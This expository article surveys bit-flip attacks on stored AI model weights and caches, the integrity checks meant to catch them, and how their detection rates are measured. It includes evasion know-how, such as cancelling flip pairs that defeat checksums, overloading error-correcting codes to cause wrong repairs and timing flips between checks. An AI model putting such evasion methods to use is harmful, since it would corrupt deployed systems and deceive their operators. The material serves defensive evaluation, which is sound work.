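# How reliably integrity checks detect deliberate bit flips in AI models

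## Stored models, bit flips and the checks that look for them

A trained AI model is a long list of numbers. Most of them are weights, which are learned in training and determine what the model computes from an input. Memory holds each weight as a short string of bits. A bit flip changes a stored 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, and the model keeps running with the changed number. Most bit flips do no noticeable harm, but a few do a great deal. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) made an image classifier no better than random guessing by flipping 13 of its 93 million weight bits.

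An integrity check is any test meant to reveal an alteration in stored data or in a running computation. Examples include checksums, error-correcting codes, hashes and behavioural tests. Many of these began as protection against accidental errors, such as those caused by a particle strike or a failing memory cell. Whether they also detect bit flips chosen by an attacker depends on details of how the data is stored.

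### How a weight sits in memory

Training usually works with floating-point numbers, which take up a lot of space. Before deployment, engineers often quantize the model: they choose a step size, divide each weight by it, round, and store the resulting small integer. With 8 bits the integer runs from −128 to 127. The usual format, two's complement, gives the top bit a value of −128 and the remaining bits the values 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. If $b_7$ is the top bit, $b_0$ the lowest and $\Delta w$ the step size, the weight $w$ satisfies

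$$\frac{w}{\Delta w} = -2^7 b_7 + \sum_{i=0}^{6} 2^i b_i .$$

A weight stored as 5 is 00000101 in bits. Flipping the lowest bit gives 00000100, or 4. Flipping the top (most significant) bit, which is the sign bit in a signed integer, gives 10000101, or −128 + 5 = −123. With a step size of 0.01, the first flip changes the weight from 0.05 to 0.04, and the second changes it from 0.05 to −1.23. In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) give the general rule that a flip in bit *j* moves the integer by 2 to the power *j*, so a flip of the top bit always moves the weight by half its range.

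A bit flip can do only limited damage to an 8-bit integer weight, because the value always stays between −128 and 127. It can change a floating-point weight far more. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. The mantissa holds the digits, and the exponent scales them by a power of two. For example, the exponent field of 0.5 holds 126. Flipping its top bit adds 128 to the field, which changes the value from 0.5 to 2 to the power 127, about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

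| Stored value | Format | Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8-bit integer | lowest | 4 |
| 5 | 8-bit integer | second from the top | 69 |
| 5 | 8-bit integer | top (sign) | −123 |
| 0.5 | 32-bit float | lowest mantissa bit | 0.50000006 |
| 0.5 | 32-bit float | top mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 32-bit float | sign | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 32-bit float | top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

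For some starting values, the flip doesn't produce a number. Flipping the top exponent bit of 1.5 sets all eight exponent bits to 1, a pattern the format reserves for infinities and "not a number" (NaN), and the result is NaN. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly gives about 3.1 × 10³⁸ for this case. Because a single exponent flip can wreck a floating-point model, Rakin and colleagues considered such models too easy a target and turned to quantized ones.

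Many large language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps the eight exponent bits and cuts the mantissa to seven. The same ranking of bits applies. According to *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026), flipping the top mantissa bit changes a normal value by a quarter to a half of its size, and flipping the sign bit negates it. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies or divides the value by 2 to the power 128, or produces an infinity or NaN.

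Engineers usually keep a few small groups of numbers in an 8-bit model at higher precision for accuracy, such as biases (constants added to a layer's output) stored as 32-bit integers, or a language model's normalization weights stored as 32-bit floats. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) measured six small and medium-sized networks and found that the 8-bit groups held between 90.3% and 99.8% of all parameter bits. A random flip therefore almost always lands in an 8-bit weight. The paper's attack targets the other groups, where the 8-bit format's limit on values does not apply, and a check that reads only the quantized weights would miss it.

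### What makes bits flip

The classic natural causes of bit flips are radiation, variations in supply voltage and ageing circuits. Operators of small devices sometimes lower the voltage deliberately, accepting some bit errors to save power. Manufacturing defects are another cause. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) puts the number of defective chips that pass factory testing and reach data centres at at least ten times the published industrial targets.

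*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard classification from the Open Compute Project, an industry body. It separates faults that leave the output unaffected, faults that the hardware repairs, faults that the hardware reports but cannot repair, and silent corruption, where a program uses an altered value and no error appears. Silent corruption is no longer rare in large-scale training. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it within 54 days of training one large model, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

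An attacker can flip bits deliberately without permission to write to the victim's data. Main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Reading a row activates it, which slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. A periodic refresh normally restores the charge in time, but if a program activates a row often enough between refreshes, some cells in the neighbouring rows change value without being written to. Researchers disclosed this effect, called Rowhammer, in 2014. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) describes it as taking tens of thousands of activations, and measurements on real chips show flips both from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. Only some cells are susceptible, as *JENGA* (2026) notes, and which ones depends on the individual chip, so an attacker who knows which bit to flip may find that the cell holding it is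 not susceptible. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the effect on graphics processors, where large models usually run.

Attackers flip bits for different purposes. *ObfusBFA* (2025) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which lower a model's accuracy overall, from targeted ones, which change the answers to certain inputs and leave the rest correct. It also points out that an attacker can flip bits in the program code that runs the model instead of the weights. Some attacks don't fit well into either the targeted or the untargeted category. Lin, Zheng and colleagues use flips to keep a language model from ending its answers, so that customers pay for far more text while the content stays largely sensible. These aims matter to the defender because a model that fails on most inputs is much easier to notice than one that fails only on inputs the attacker chose.

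### Three families of check

One family of checks compares the stored bits with a reference signature, a short value that the defender computes from the intact data and keeps somewhere safe. The simplest signature is a sum. If a block holds the weights 5, −20 and 31, its sum is 16. Flipping the top bit of 5 turns it into −123, which changes the sum to −112, and the check detects the change. But if the top bit of −20 is flipped too, that weight becomes 108, the sum returns to 16, and the block passes the check with two of its three weights badly wrong. Stronger signatures make such matches rarer or harder to arrange. For modern cryptographic hashes, nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same signature.

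Memory with error-correcting codes (ECC) stores a few extra bits with each group of data bits, and together they form a codeword. The extra bits are computed from the data so that a small error can be located. Ordinary memory ECC corrects one flipped bit per codeword and detects two. Three or more can go undetected, and some cloud providers leave ECC off by default on certain graphics cards because it takes up memory and slows the card. In a variant made for AI models, Rahaman and colleagues avoid using additional memory by hiding the extra bits in the lowest-order bits of less sensitive weights, where a change from 5 to 4 hardly matters. Codes can often restore the original bits, whereas a mismatch in a plain signature means the operator has to reload the model.

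The remaining methods monitor the model's behaviour rather than its stored bits. An operator can give the model test questions with known answers, or run a smaller model beside it and look for disagreements, as in DeepDyve, one of the defences that Abumandour and colleagues test. *BARE-AI* (2026) uses performance monitors built into the hardware. These methods can reveal flips in the weights, in the code or in intermediate results, but only if the flip has a visible effect. For example, one common check, which needs very little computation, raises an alarm when a calculation produces an infinity or NaN. In Tung and colleagues' simulations of faulty graphics processors, such values made up only 1.01% of corrupted outputs.

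### Traces: data without a fixed reference

Numbers other than the weights are also worth protecting. A running model produces intermediate values called activations. A language model also stores numbers called keys and values for each piece of text it has processed, and reuses them for every further word. A trace is any activations, cached keys and values, or recorded output that someone keeps, reuses or checks later.

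Tampering with a trace differs from tampering with weights mainly in what the defender can compare against. Weights stay the same between release and the next update, so the defender can compute their signature once, on a trusted machine, and use it for months. A trace changes with every input, so it has no fixed reference signature. The defender can compute one only after the run has produced the data, and a match then proves only that the data hasn't changed since. If a flip had already corrupted the weights or the calculation, the signature will still match the incorrect data.

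Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, built a check along these lines for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. When many requests begin with the same text, such as an operator's standing instructions, vLLM stores one copy of the keys and values for that text, which all the requests read. The check hashes each shared block when it is complete, hashes it again at every reuse, and discards it if the two hashes differ. Repeating the original computation and comparing the results bit by bit could report tampering when nothing was altered, because graphics processors do not always add floating-point numbers in the same order, and the rounding can differ slightly from one run to the next.

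A flipped weight is present in every later run of the model, but a flipped bit in a shared block affects only the requests that read that block while it stays in memory, so other customers of the same service see nothing unusual.

### Who chose the bits, and what they knew

In most experiments on integrity checks, researchers use software to flip the stored bits directly, a method known as fault injection. The meaning of the results depends on how they chose which bits to flip.

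Random flips have positions drawn by chance from a stated set of bits. The set needs to be stated because it can decide the outcome. On average, one flip in eight hits a sign bit if the draw covers every bit of an 8-bit weight, but every flip does if the draw covers only sign bits. A common model, which Rahaman and colleagues also use, flips each stored bit independently with the same small probability. This model is convenient but only roughly approximates accidental flips. When Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects in the logic of a data-centre graphics processor, fewer than 40% of the resulting bit-flip corruptions involved a single bit, and flips became rarer towards the most significant bit. Those faults were in computing circuits, so the pattern may not hold for memory cells. Still, isolated, evenly spread flips don't represent even all the accidental corruption that occurs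 in practice, so a check tuned to them may miss some of it.

Searched flips are flips that an attacker has chosen for their effect on the model. They cluster where they do the most damage, in sensitive layers and high-order bits, so they are not distributed like random flips. If the attacker doesn't know about the check, it may catch the flips easily. An informed attacker knows about the check and searches for flips that do the damage without triggering it. The pair of sign flips that kept the sum at 16 is a small example.

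The difficulty of the search depends first on what the attacker knows about the model. In the comparison by Abumandour and colleagues, all eight earlier attacks on parameters require all or some of the weights, and half also require test data. Their own attack requires only the architecture, meaning the layout of the layers and the sizes of their parts. Many developers also publish their models' weights for download, so secrecy of the weights is a weak defence for those models.

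Rahaman and colleagues test their error-correcting code against attackers with increasing knowledge of it: one who runs published attacks unmodified, one who adapts by scoring flips on the model after correction, one who knows the code and its layout, and one who also holds the secret key. The key determines which weights share a codeword, so an attacker who has read the whole description but lacks the key cannot tell which flips would fall in the same codeword and overwhelm it.

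A key can protect a reference signature in a similar way. Without a key, an attacker who can overwrite both the weights and the stored signature can compute a new signature that matches the altered weights. A keyed signature is harder to forge, but the protection depends on where the key is kept. In the hardware version of *SANAI*, the secret comes from fuses on the chip, outside the memory that holds the model.

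## How the reliability of a check is measured

Published detection rates differ in both the attacker assumed and what is counted, so two checks with the same published rate can offer very different protection.

### Counting flips and counting attacks

The detection rate per flip is the share of flipped bits that a check reports. The detection rate per attack is the share of attacks, each consisting of one or more flips, in which the check raises at least one alarm. Each detection rate has a corresponding miss rate, which is one minus the detection rate.

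The detection rates in *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) and *HASHTAG* (2021) are not directly comparable, because *RADAR* counts detected flips and *HASHTAG* counts detected attacks. *RADAR* reports that its check found on average 9.6 of the 10 flips in each attack on an image classifier, or 96%. *HASHTAG* compares hashes of selected layers, marks the model as tampered with if it finds one mismatch, and reports detecting 100% of attacks.

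Suppose an attack flips ten bits and a check catches each flip with probability 0.96, independently of the others. The check catches all ten with probability 0.96¹⁰, or 0.665, so it misses at least one in about a third of attacks (1 − 0.665 = 0.335). It misses all ten with probability 0.04¹⁰, about one in a hundred trillion. If the operator reloads the whole model after any alarm, flips remain only when the check misses all ten. If the operator repairs only the places where the check raised an alarm, as Li and colleagues do by setting the affected weights to zero, every missed flip stays in the model, so the probability that some remain is 0.335.

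Researchers also disagree on what counts as a miss. *Artificial neural networks for online error detection* (2021) defines a true positive as an incorrect output that the detector flags, and a true negative as a correct output that it lets pass. Under this definition, failing to flag a bit flip is not a miss if the output is still correct. Someone evaluating a checksum would count it as one. The difference matters for targeted attacks, where the flipped weights may leave the output correct until the model receives an input chosen by the attacker.

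The false-alarm rate is the share of checks on intact data that report tampering. It is normally zero for a check that compares stored bits with a reference signature, because the same bits always give the same signature. A check on behaviour usually needs a threshold for how unusual the model's behaviour may be, and lowering that threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a check that always raises an alarm detects all tampering. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% is a nuisance in practice. An hourly check would produce about 88 false alarms a year, and there may be no real attack in that time.

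*BARE-AI* reports detection accuracy as its headline figure, with up to 98% for vision models and 74% to 95% for language models. Detection accuracy usually means the share of all test runs, both intact and attacked, that a detector classifies correctly. It therefore depends on what proportion of the runs are intact. If nine in ten are intact, a detector that never raises an alarm is 90% accurate.

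### Delay, coverage and damage

An alarm also has to come in time. Suppose an operator verifies the weights every ten minutes and the model answers 50 requests a second. A flip at a random moment then affects 15,000 answers on average before the next check. An attacker who can time the flip to land just after a check will affect nearly 30,000. Li and colleagues point to earlier attacks that went undetected between periodic checks, and their own check runs whenever the chip fetches weights from main memory.

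Coverage is the share of stored bits that a check reads. Rahaman and colleagues show the effect of low coverage. After a 500-flip attack on an image classifier, their code repaired every codeword, but the model's accuracy stayed at 1.5% because the code covered only 10% of the weights and the flips in the other 90% remained. The code protected the top four of the eight bits in each covered weight, or about 5% of all weight bits. A check like this can detect every flip in the bits it reads but only about 5% of flips drawn from all of the weights.

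Missed flips also differ in how much damage they do, so *Artificial neural networks for online error detection* reports both the miss rate and the average relative size of the missed errors. For an AI model, the natural equivalent of error size is the accuracy left after the undetected flips. This measure suits attacks that degrade the whole model. A targeted attack hardly changes overall accuracy, so a more useful measure is the share of the chosen inputs for which the model gives the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

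For a defender, the most relevant measure is the number of bit flips an attacker needs to do a stated amount of damage without setting off an alarm. Rahaman and colleagues report a related figure for error correction. In a version of their code without the secret key, an attacker who knew the layout needed about 600 errors to do the damage that 26 flips did to an undefended language model. Any such count is an upper limit on the number an attacker really needs, since a better search might find a smaller set of flips.

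### Why misses come together

The calculation with 0.96¹⁰ assumed that each flip escapes or fails to escape on its own. Without that assumption, a per-flip rate of 96% says surprisingly little about whole attacks. Take 1,000 attacks of ten flips each, in which a check misses 400 of the 10,000 flips:

| How the 400 missed flips are distributed | Attacks with at least one unreported flip | Attacks with no alarm at all |
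|---|---|---|
| Independently | about 335 | practically none |
| One per attack | 400 | 0 |
| Two per attack | 200 | 0 |
| Ten per attack | 40 | 40 |

Every row has the same detection rate per flip. In the last row, one attack in 25 succeeds without any alarm.

A check that adds up weights tends to miss flips in pairs, because two opposite top-bit flips in the same group cancel and leave the sum unchanged. Whether the check catches the first flip therefore depends on where the second one falls.

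This is a minor complication for accidental flips, because two flips rarely land in the same group. An informed attacker, however, can choose each second flip to cancel the first, so an attack of ten flips made up of five opposite pairs leaves every sum unchanged. Multiplying probabilities is then invalid, because the attacker did not choose the flips at random. A defender can restore some randomness by keeping the grouping secret, as Li and colleagues do, but the result then depends on the secret rather than on the distribution of flips.

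### What trials can establish

Suppose a check misses an unknown share $m$ of attacks, and researchers run $n$ independent trials without a single miss. The probability of such a clean record is $(1-m)^n$. Setting it to 0.05 gives the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, known as the 95% upper limit:

$$m_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. For 100 trials the limit is about 3%, and for 1,000 trials it is about 0.3%. To show that a check misses fewer than one attack in a million, researchers need about three million trials without a miss.

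Rahaman and colleagues tested their scheme against a stealthy attack that flipped between 1 and 100 bits in a small language model, and detected it in all 20 trials. With 20 trials, the exact 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 13.9%. A check that misses one attack in eight would still detect all 20 about 7% of the time. The same formula applies to false alarms, so a check that raises none in 20 runs on intact data could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 14%.

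Very small miss rates need similar care. Li and colleagues also ran a million rounds of ten random top-bit flips on a layer of 512 weights, and they report a miss rate of 10⁻⁶ for their smallest groups, which corresponds to one missed round. With one miss in $n$ trials, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 4.7/$n$, so the true rate for such rounds could be nearly five times as high as the reported one. Even that rate would be excellent for random flips of the top bit.

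The limit holds only if the trials are independent. A hundred attacks of ten flips each are a hundred trials, and counting each flip as a trial would make the limit look ten times tighter than it is. Repeating attacks on one trained model is also weak evidence about a second model with different weights.

Engineers who study accidental faults have developed these methods furthest. In statistical fault injection, they define a population of possible faults, inject a sample of them, and estimate the failure rate of the whole population with a stated confidence level and error margin. *Artificial neural networks for online error detection* used 192,000 injections for a confidence level of 99% and an average error margin of about 1%. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, reduced the number of injections needed for a given precision by up to 72 times. They noticed that flipping the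 same bit of a floating-point number can be harmless or disastrous depending on the number's original value, so they divided the values in each layer into intervals that react similarly. An interval then receives a number of injections proportional to

$$W\sqrt{r(1-r)},$$

where $W$ is how often values in the interval occur and $r$ is a risk score between 0 and 1, calculated from how much the flip changes the value.

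This formula works well for estimating an average, which makes it poorly suited to finding an attack. Rare values get few injections because they contribute little to the average. Values with a risk score near 1 also get few, because the outcome is nearly certain and more samples would add little precision. The formula therefore rarely tests rare weights whose flip almost certainly wrecks the model, which are the ones an attacker is looking for. Bires and colleagues don't claim that it finds attacks. They study single, independent flips and leave multi-bit and correlated faults out of scope.

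The 3/$n$ limit likewise holds only for attacks drawn the same way as the trials, so a million random trials put no limit on the miss rate for flips that someone has selected.

### Average and worst case

The difference can be written down precisely. Let $F$ be a set of flips, and let $m(F)$ be the probability that the check raises no alarm when those flips occur. For a check with no secret or random element, $m(F)$ is either 0 or 1. With a secret key, it is a probability over the possible keys. Random testing draws $F$ from some distribution $D$ and estimates the average

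$$\bar m = \mathbb{E}_{F \sim D}\,[m(F)],$$

whereas security depends on the maximum

$$m^{*} = \max_{F \in \mathcal{A}} m(F),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ contains every flip set that does the damage the attacker wants and that the attacker can produce within a budget. A single bad set in $\mathcal{A}$ brings $m^{*}$ to 1 for a check without a key, and it may be so rare among random draws that $\bar m$ is practically zero.

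Consider a layer of 512 eight-bit weights, divided into groups of 32, and a check that compares the plain sum of each group with a stored value. Suppose about half of the stored bits in each position are 1. Two random flips go undetected only if they fall in the same group, in the same bit position, and in opposite directions. This happens in about 0.4% of cases if the flips are drawn from all eight bit positions, and in about 3% if they are drawn only from the top bit of each weight. An attacker who knows the groups can evade the same check every time by choosing a pair that cancels. A test of 100 random pairs drawn from all bits has about a two-in-three chance of finding no misses, which would give a measured detection rate of 100%.

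Rahaman and colleagues built a secondary hardware checker that shows the same problem on a smaller scale. It catches every flip of the second-highest bit, half of the flips in the bit below it, and no flips of the sign bit. Its detection rate is 50% when averaged equally over those three positions, but zero against an attacker who flips only sign bits. For their main design, they therefore used a different checker that catches single flips in every position.

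Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) model the damage from both random and deliberate flips in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*. For random flips, they use the common model in which every stored bit has the same flip probability, and average the network's errors over many draws. In their adversarial model, an attacker with full access to the network flips up to $\epsilon$ bits to maximize its loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Ordinary memory ECC corrects one flip per codeword, and they calculate that at a random bit error rate of 1%, which is very high, 13.5% of 64-bit words contain two or more errors. An attacker can aim several flips at the same word instead of relying on chance.

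Finding the maximum by trying every flip set is usually impractical. A model with 93 million weight bits has about 4 × 10¹⁵ possible pairs of flips, and far more sets of ten. Researchers therefore use gradients, which estimate how much each change would raise the loss, to search for damaging sets. Finding an undetected attack proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but a weak search can miss attacks that exist, so only a proof can rule out the remaining sets.

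### The attacker's budget

The maximum also depends on which sets $\mathcal{A}$ contains. An attacker with unlimited flips could replace the entire model, so any claim of robustness must specify a limit on the number of flips. Stutz and colleagues allowed up to 320 adversarial flips. Under that limit, their specially trained image classifier had a test error of 26.22%, while an unprotected one did no better than guessing.

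The attacker's budget also includes limits on where the flips can fall. Stutz and colleagues let the attacker flip at most one bit in each weight, to simplify the mathematics. The strongest code in *SANAI* can correct 12 errors in a codeword covering 12 weights, so an attacker needs at least 13 flips among those weights to overwhelm it. One flip per weight allows only 12, so under that restriction the code would appear unbreakable on the weights it protects, however many flips the evaluation allowed in total.

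Real memory also limits attackers, because only some cells can be flipped. Abumandour and colleagues point out that most earlier attacks need every bit on the attacker's list to flip. When they simulated memory with only 0.01 flippable bits per million, none of the three attacks in their comparison reduced any model to guessing. Their own attack, which can use a flip in any bit of certain high-precision numbers, reduced models to guessing in up to 84% of runs. Being able to flip any ten bits is therefore very different from being able to flip ten bits only where the memory is weak. Stutz and colleagues knowingly assume an unrealistically strong attacker, which is safer for testing a defence but exaggerates the danger of any particular attack.

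A check's reliability also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If a keyed check misses a given attack with probability 0.001 and the operator investigates after the first alarm, the attacker has one chance in a thousand of succeeding. If the system silently reloads the weights and continues running, an attacker who gets 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

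Published evaluations have often left these limits out. In *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Hector, Moëllic and colleagues examined experiments with the attack that Rakin and colleagues introduced in 2019, and noted that the maximum number of flips is "hardly ever mentioned". The attacker continues until the model is guessing. To see how this goal affects the results, they trained two kinds of image classifier, ResNet-20 and VGG-11, five times each from different random starting weights, and attacked each trained model five times. Both kinds sort pictures into ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. For each kind, the table gives the lowest and highest of the five models' average flip counts.

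| Accuracy the attack has to reach | Flips needed, ResNet-20 | Flips needed, VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6 to 3.6 | 3.0 to 4.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 to 6.6 | 6.6 to 9.0 |
| 25% | 3.6 to 12.4 | 13.2 to 19.6 |
| 11% | 7.0 to 27.4 | 42.6 to 113.2 |

Most of the flips, and most of the variation, occur in the final drop from 25% to 11%, when the model is already useless. Hector and colleagues conclude that researchers should fix a budget or at least report results at several levels of damage.

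Their criticism is about the strength of attacks, but it also applies to integrity checks, because an attack with more flips gives a check more chances to detect it. A mediocre check that catches each flip independently with probability 0.5 would miss a three-flip attack, which is enough to bring some of the VGG-11 models down to 75%, one time in eight. It would almost never miss an attack of 70 flips. Testing the check only on attacks that reduce the model to guessing would therefore make it look almost perfect.

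Training choices also changed the results. Raising the learning rate tenfold, which makes each training update move the weights further, made no difference for ResNet-20. For a simple fully connected network, it changed the number of flips needed to reduce accuracy to guessing by about 45. A defence that forces an attacker to make a few dozen more flips may therefore have done no more than a different training setting would. Hector and colleagues also found two averages for one VGG-11 model in an earlier paper by He, Rakin and colleagues, 56.6 flips in one experiment and 16.4 in another. Their own runs of the original code gave about 56. The model released for reproducing the work needed only 10 flips, but in each of its layers one weight was close to 3 in size and all the others were close to zero. Since the largest weight sets the step size, flipping a sign bit moved any weight in the layer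 by about 3, far more than in a normally trained model.

Testing a defence only against the standard attack can underestimate how few flips an attacker needs. Hector and colleagues added one convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filter across the whole image) to the front of the simple network. The standard attack, which could choose any bit, made almost all its flips in the last layer. When they restricted it to the new first layer, it needed over 50 fewer flips to bring accuracy down to 20%. The unrestricted attack did worse because the standard search picks one flip at a time and misses flips that work well in combination. On the network without the extra layer, the restriction made the attack weaker, so testers can't rely on a single variant. These were small classifiers, and the exact numbers won't transfer to large language models, but the weakness of searching one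 flip at a time doesn't depend on the size of the model.

The way researchers summarize repeated attacks also affects comparisons. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) lists attacks by the number of flips and the resulting loss of accuracy, and marks some entries as the best of five trials. Reporting the best result can be right for security, since an attacker with a copy of the model can rehearse several attacks and carry out only the best one. But a best result isn't directly comparable to an average, and an average of 9.6 detected flips out of 10 doesn't show how many the check detected in the attack where it did worst.

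### What an evaluation has to state

A reader can interpret a detection rate only if the evaluation gives at least the following:

- whether the rate counts flips or whole attacks, and whether harmless flips count as misses
- how the researchers chose the flips, from which set of bits, and how many in each attack
- what the attacker knew about the model, the check and any key, and whether the search took the check into account
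- the attacker's limits, including which bits can flip, how many per weight or word, and how many attempts
- the number of independent trials and of separately trained models, with the confidence limit and the worst result as well as the average
- the false-alarm rate on intact data, and the longest delay before an alarm
- the share of stored bits that the check reads, and the damage done by the flips it missed

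## What mathematics guarantees, and what each guarantee assumes

For some checks, a short proof covers every possible set of flips. Most of these proofs come from coding theory, the study of how a few extra bits can reveal or repair errors in data. Others come from cryptography. Each proof assumes certain conditions, such as a limit on the number of flips or a secret that the attacker doesn't have. A guarantee that holds for random flips caused by cosmic rays can provide no protection against an attacker who chooses which bits to flip.

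### Parity and sums

The simplest check is a parity bit. The defender counts the 1s in a block and adds a bit that makes the total even. Each flip then switches the total between even and odd, so parity detects every odd number of flips and misses every even number, whether the flips are random or chosen. An attacker can therefore evade the check by flipping any two bits in the block.

Adding up the weights catches more pairs of flips, because two flips cancel only if they change the sum by opposite amounts. But many checksums keep only the lowest bits of the sum. Koopman, Driscoll and Hall (2015), in *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, point out that this protects the top bit of each added value less well than the others. In an 8-bit weight, the top bit is the sign bit, which attackers prefer to flip. Flipping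 it changes the sum by 128 up or down, so two such flips change the sum by −256, 0 or 256. An 8-bit checksum wraps around at 256, so it stays the same in all three cases and misses any two sign flips among the weights it covers. If the checksum wraps around at 255 instead, two sign flips in the same direction change it by 1, and only opposite flips cancel.

The Fletcher checksum adds a second sum, in which each block counts in proportion to its position, so two opposite flips that cancel in the first sum usually don't cancel in the second. With one-byte blocks and sums that wrap around at 255, it detects every pair of flips in up to 254 bytes of data. *Large-Block Modular Addition Checksum Algorithms* (Koopman, 2023) explains that this limit exists because two bytes exactly 255 places apart count equally in the second sum, so opposite flips in them cancel in both sums. Koopman's design uses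 larger blocks to protect considerably longer data, but he calls checksum calculations "inherently insecure" and recommends them only against accidental corruption.

### Minimum distance

The minimum distance *d* of a code is the smallest number of flips that turns one valid codeword into another. Fewer than *d* flips can't produce another valid codeword, so a checker that only tests for validity detects every such pattern. Parity has a minimum distance of 2, and the Fletcher checksum has one of 3 on short blocks. The checker may still detect most patterns of *d* or more flips, but it misses at least one.

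This guarantee is useful against attackers because the proof doesn't depend on how the flips came about. Even an attacker who knows the code completely can't avoid detection if they can flip at most *d* − 1 bits in a codeword.

The minimum distance usually falls as the protected data gets longer. One example is the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which networks and storage devices use widely. A CRC treats the data as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number called the generator, and stores the remainder. The division uses arithmetic without carries, so adding two bits is XOR, which gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Koopman and colleagues give exact limits for CRC-32, the common version with a 32-bit remainder. The numbers of whole 8-bit weights in the table follow from their figures.

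| Longest block (data bits) | Whole 8-bit weights | CRC-32 detects every pattern of |
|---|---|---|
| 268 | 33 | up to 5 flips |
| 2,974 | 371 | up to 4 flips |
| 91,607 | 11,450 | up to 3 flips |
| 4,294,967,292 | about 537 million | up to 2 flips |

A single layer of an image classifier can have over two million weights, so one CRC-32 for the whole layer guarantees detection of only two flips. If the defender splits the layer into blocks of 33 weights, each with its own CRC-32, an attacker needs at least six flips in each block they touch to avoid an alarm. The signatures add 4 bytes for every 33 bytes of weights, or 12% more memory.

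Combining two weak checks can also increase the distance. Koopman and colleagues examined ARINC-629, an aviation communication standard that adds a parity bit to every 16-bit word and a simple checksum to the whole message. An error must change at least two words to get past the checksum, and flip at least two bits in each changed word to get past parity. In their simulations, the combination had a minimum distance of 4, although each check alone has a distance of 2.

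A check with a larger minimum distance can still miss more changes overall. On 1,024 bits of data, a simple 32-bit sum always detects a single flip but misses about 1.6% of random pairs of flips. An ideal 32-bit hash, whose output looks random, isn't guaranteed to detect even a single flip, but it misses only about one change in 4.3 billion.

### When a repair makes things worse

A code can also repair errors by changing a damaged codeword to the nearest valid one. Repair uses up some of the distance. To repair up to *t* flips and still report up to *s* flips, where *s* is at least *t*, a code needs

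$$d \ge t + s + 1 .$$

With a distance of 3, a decoder can detect any two flips or repair any single flip, but it can't do both, because two flips may look the same as one flip somewhere else. In *Exploiting Correcting Codes*, Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues describe how memory designers solve this by adding one more parity bit. That raises the distance to 4, which guarantees that the decoder can correct one flip and detect two, but not that it can handle three.

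A small version of this code shows what can happen then. Take a weight stored in 4 bits, which count −8, 4, 2 and 1, with the value 5, or 0101. The code puts these data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of an eight-bit codeword. The other four positions hold check bits:

- Position 1 makes the number of 1s in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 even.
- Position 2 does the same for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Position 4 does the same for positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.
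- Position 8 makes the number of 1s in the whole codeword even.

The codeword for 5 is 01001011. When the decoder reads it back, it repeats the four counts. If the whole codeword has an odd number of 1s, the decoder treats the error as a single flip. It finds the flip's position by adding the numbers (1, 2 or 4) of the groups that failed. If none failed, the flip must be in position 8. If the whole codeword has an even number of 1s but some group fails, the decoder reports an error it can't repair.

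| Flipped positions | Groups that fail | Whole codeword | Decoder's response | Value read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 and 2 | odd | flips position 3 back | 5 |
| 3 and 5 | 2 and 4 | even | reports an error | none |
| 1, 2 and 8 | 1 and 2 | odd | flips position 3 | −3 |
| 3, 5 and 6 | none | odd | flips position 8 | −5 |
| 3, 5, 6 and 8 | none | even | none | −5 |

The decoder cannot distinguish the first row from the third. In the third row, all three flips were in check bits, and the weight was intact until the decoder wrongly flipped its sign bit. An operator reading the error log would see one routine correction. In this small code, any three flips cause a wrong repair.

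Larger codes detect some of these cases. Ordinary server memory stores 8 check bits with every 64 data bits, so the check has 256 possible results. One result means no error, 72 point to a single flipped bit, and the rest make the decoder report an error. If corruption makes all 256 results equally likely, the decoder accepts or wrongly repairs the corrupted data in 73 of 256 cases, or 28.5%. The same 8 bits would miss only one case in 256, or 0.4%, if they were used just for detection. Three flips always give one of the 128 results that indicate an odd number of flips. If those are about equally likely, the decoder changes the data to another wrong value in about 72 of 128 cases, or 56%.

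Irvin (2001), *Embedding a secondary communication channel transparently within a cyclic redundancy check (CRC)*, derives the general rule while working on a different problem. If a receiver can undo *M* error patterns (counting no error as one) and accepts the result each time, it misses random corruption *M* times as often as a receiver that only detects errors. Measurements of a stronger code fit the same pattern. Rahaman and colleagues built a hardware checker that corrects two flips per block, and it silently made a wrong repair in 47.21% of blocks with three flips. Their detection-only checkers raised an alarm instead, which is one reason their main hardware design leaves repair to software.

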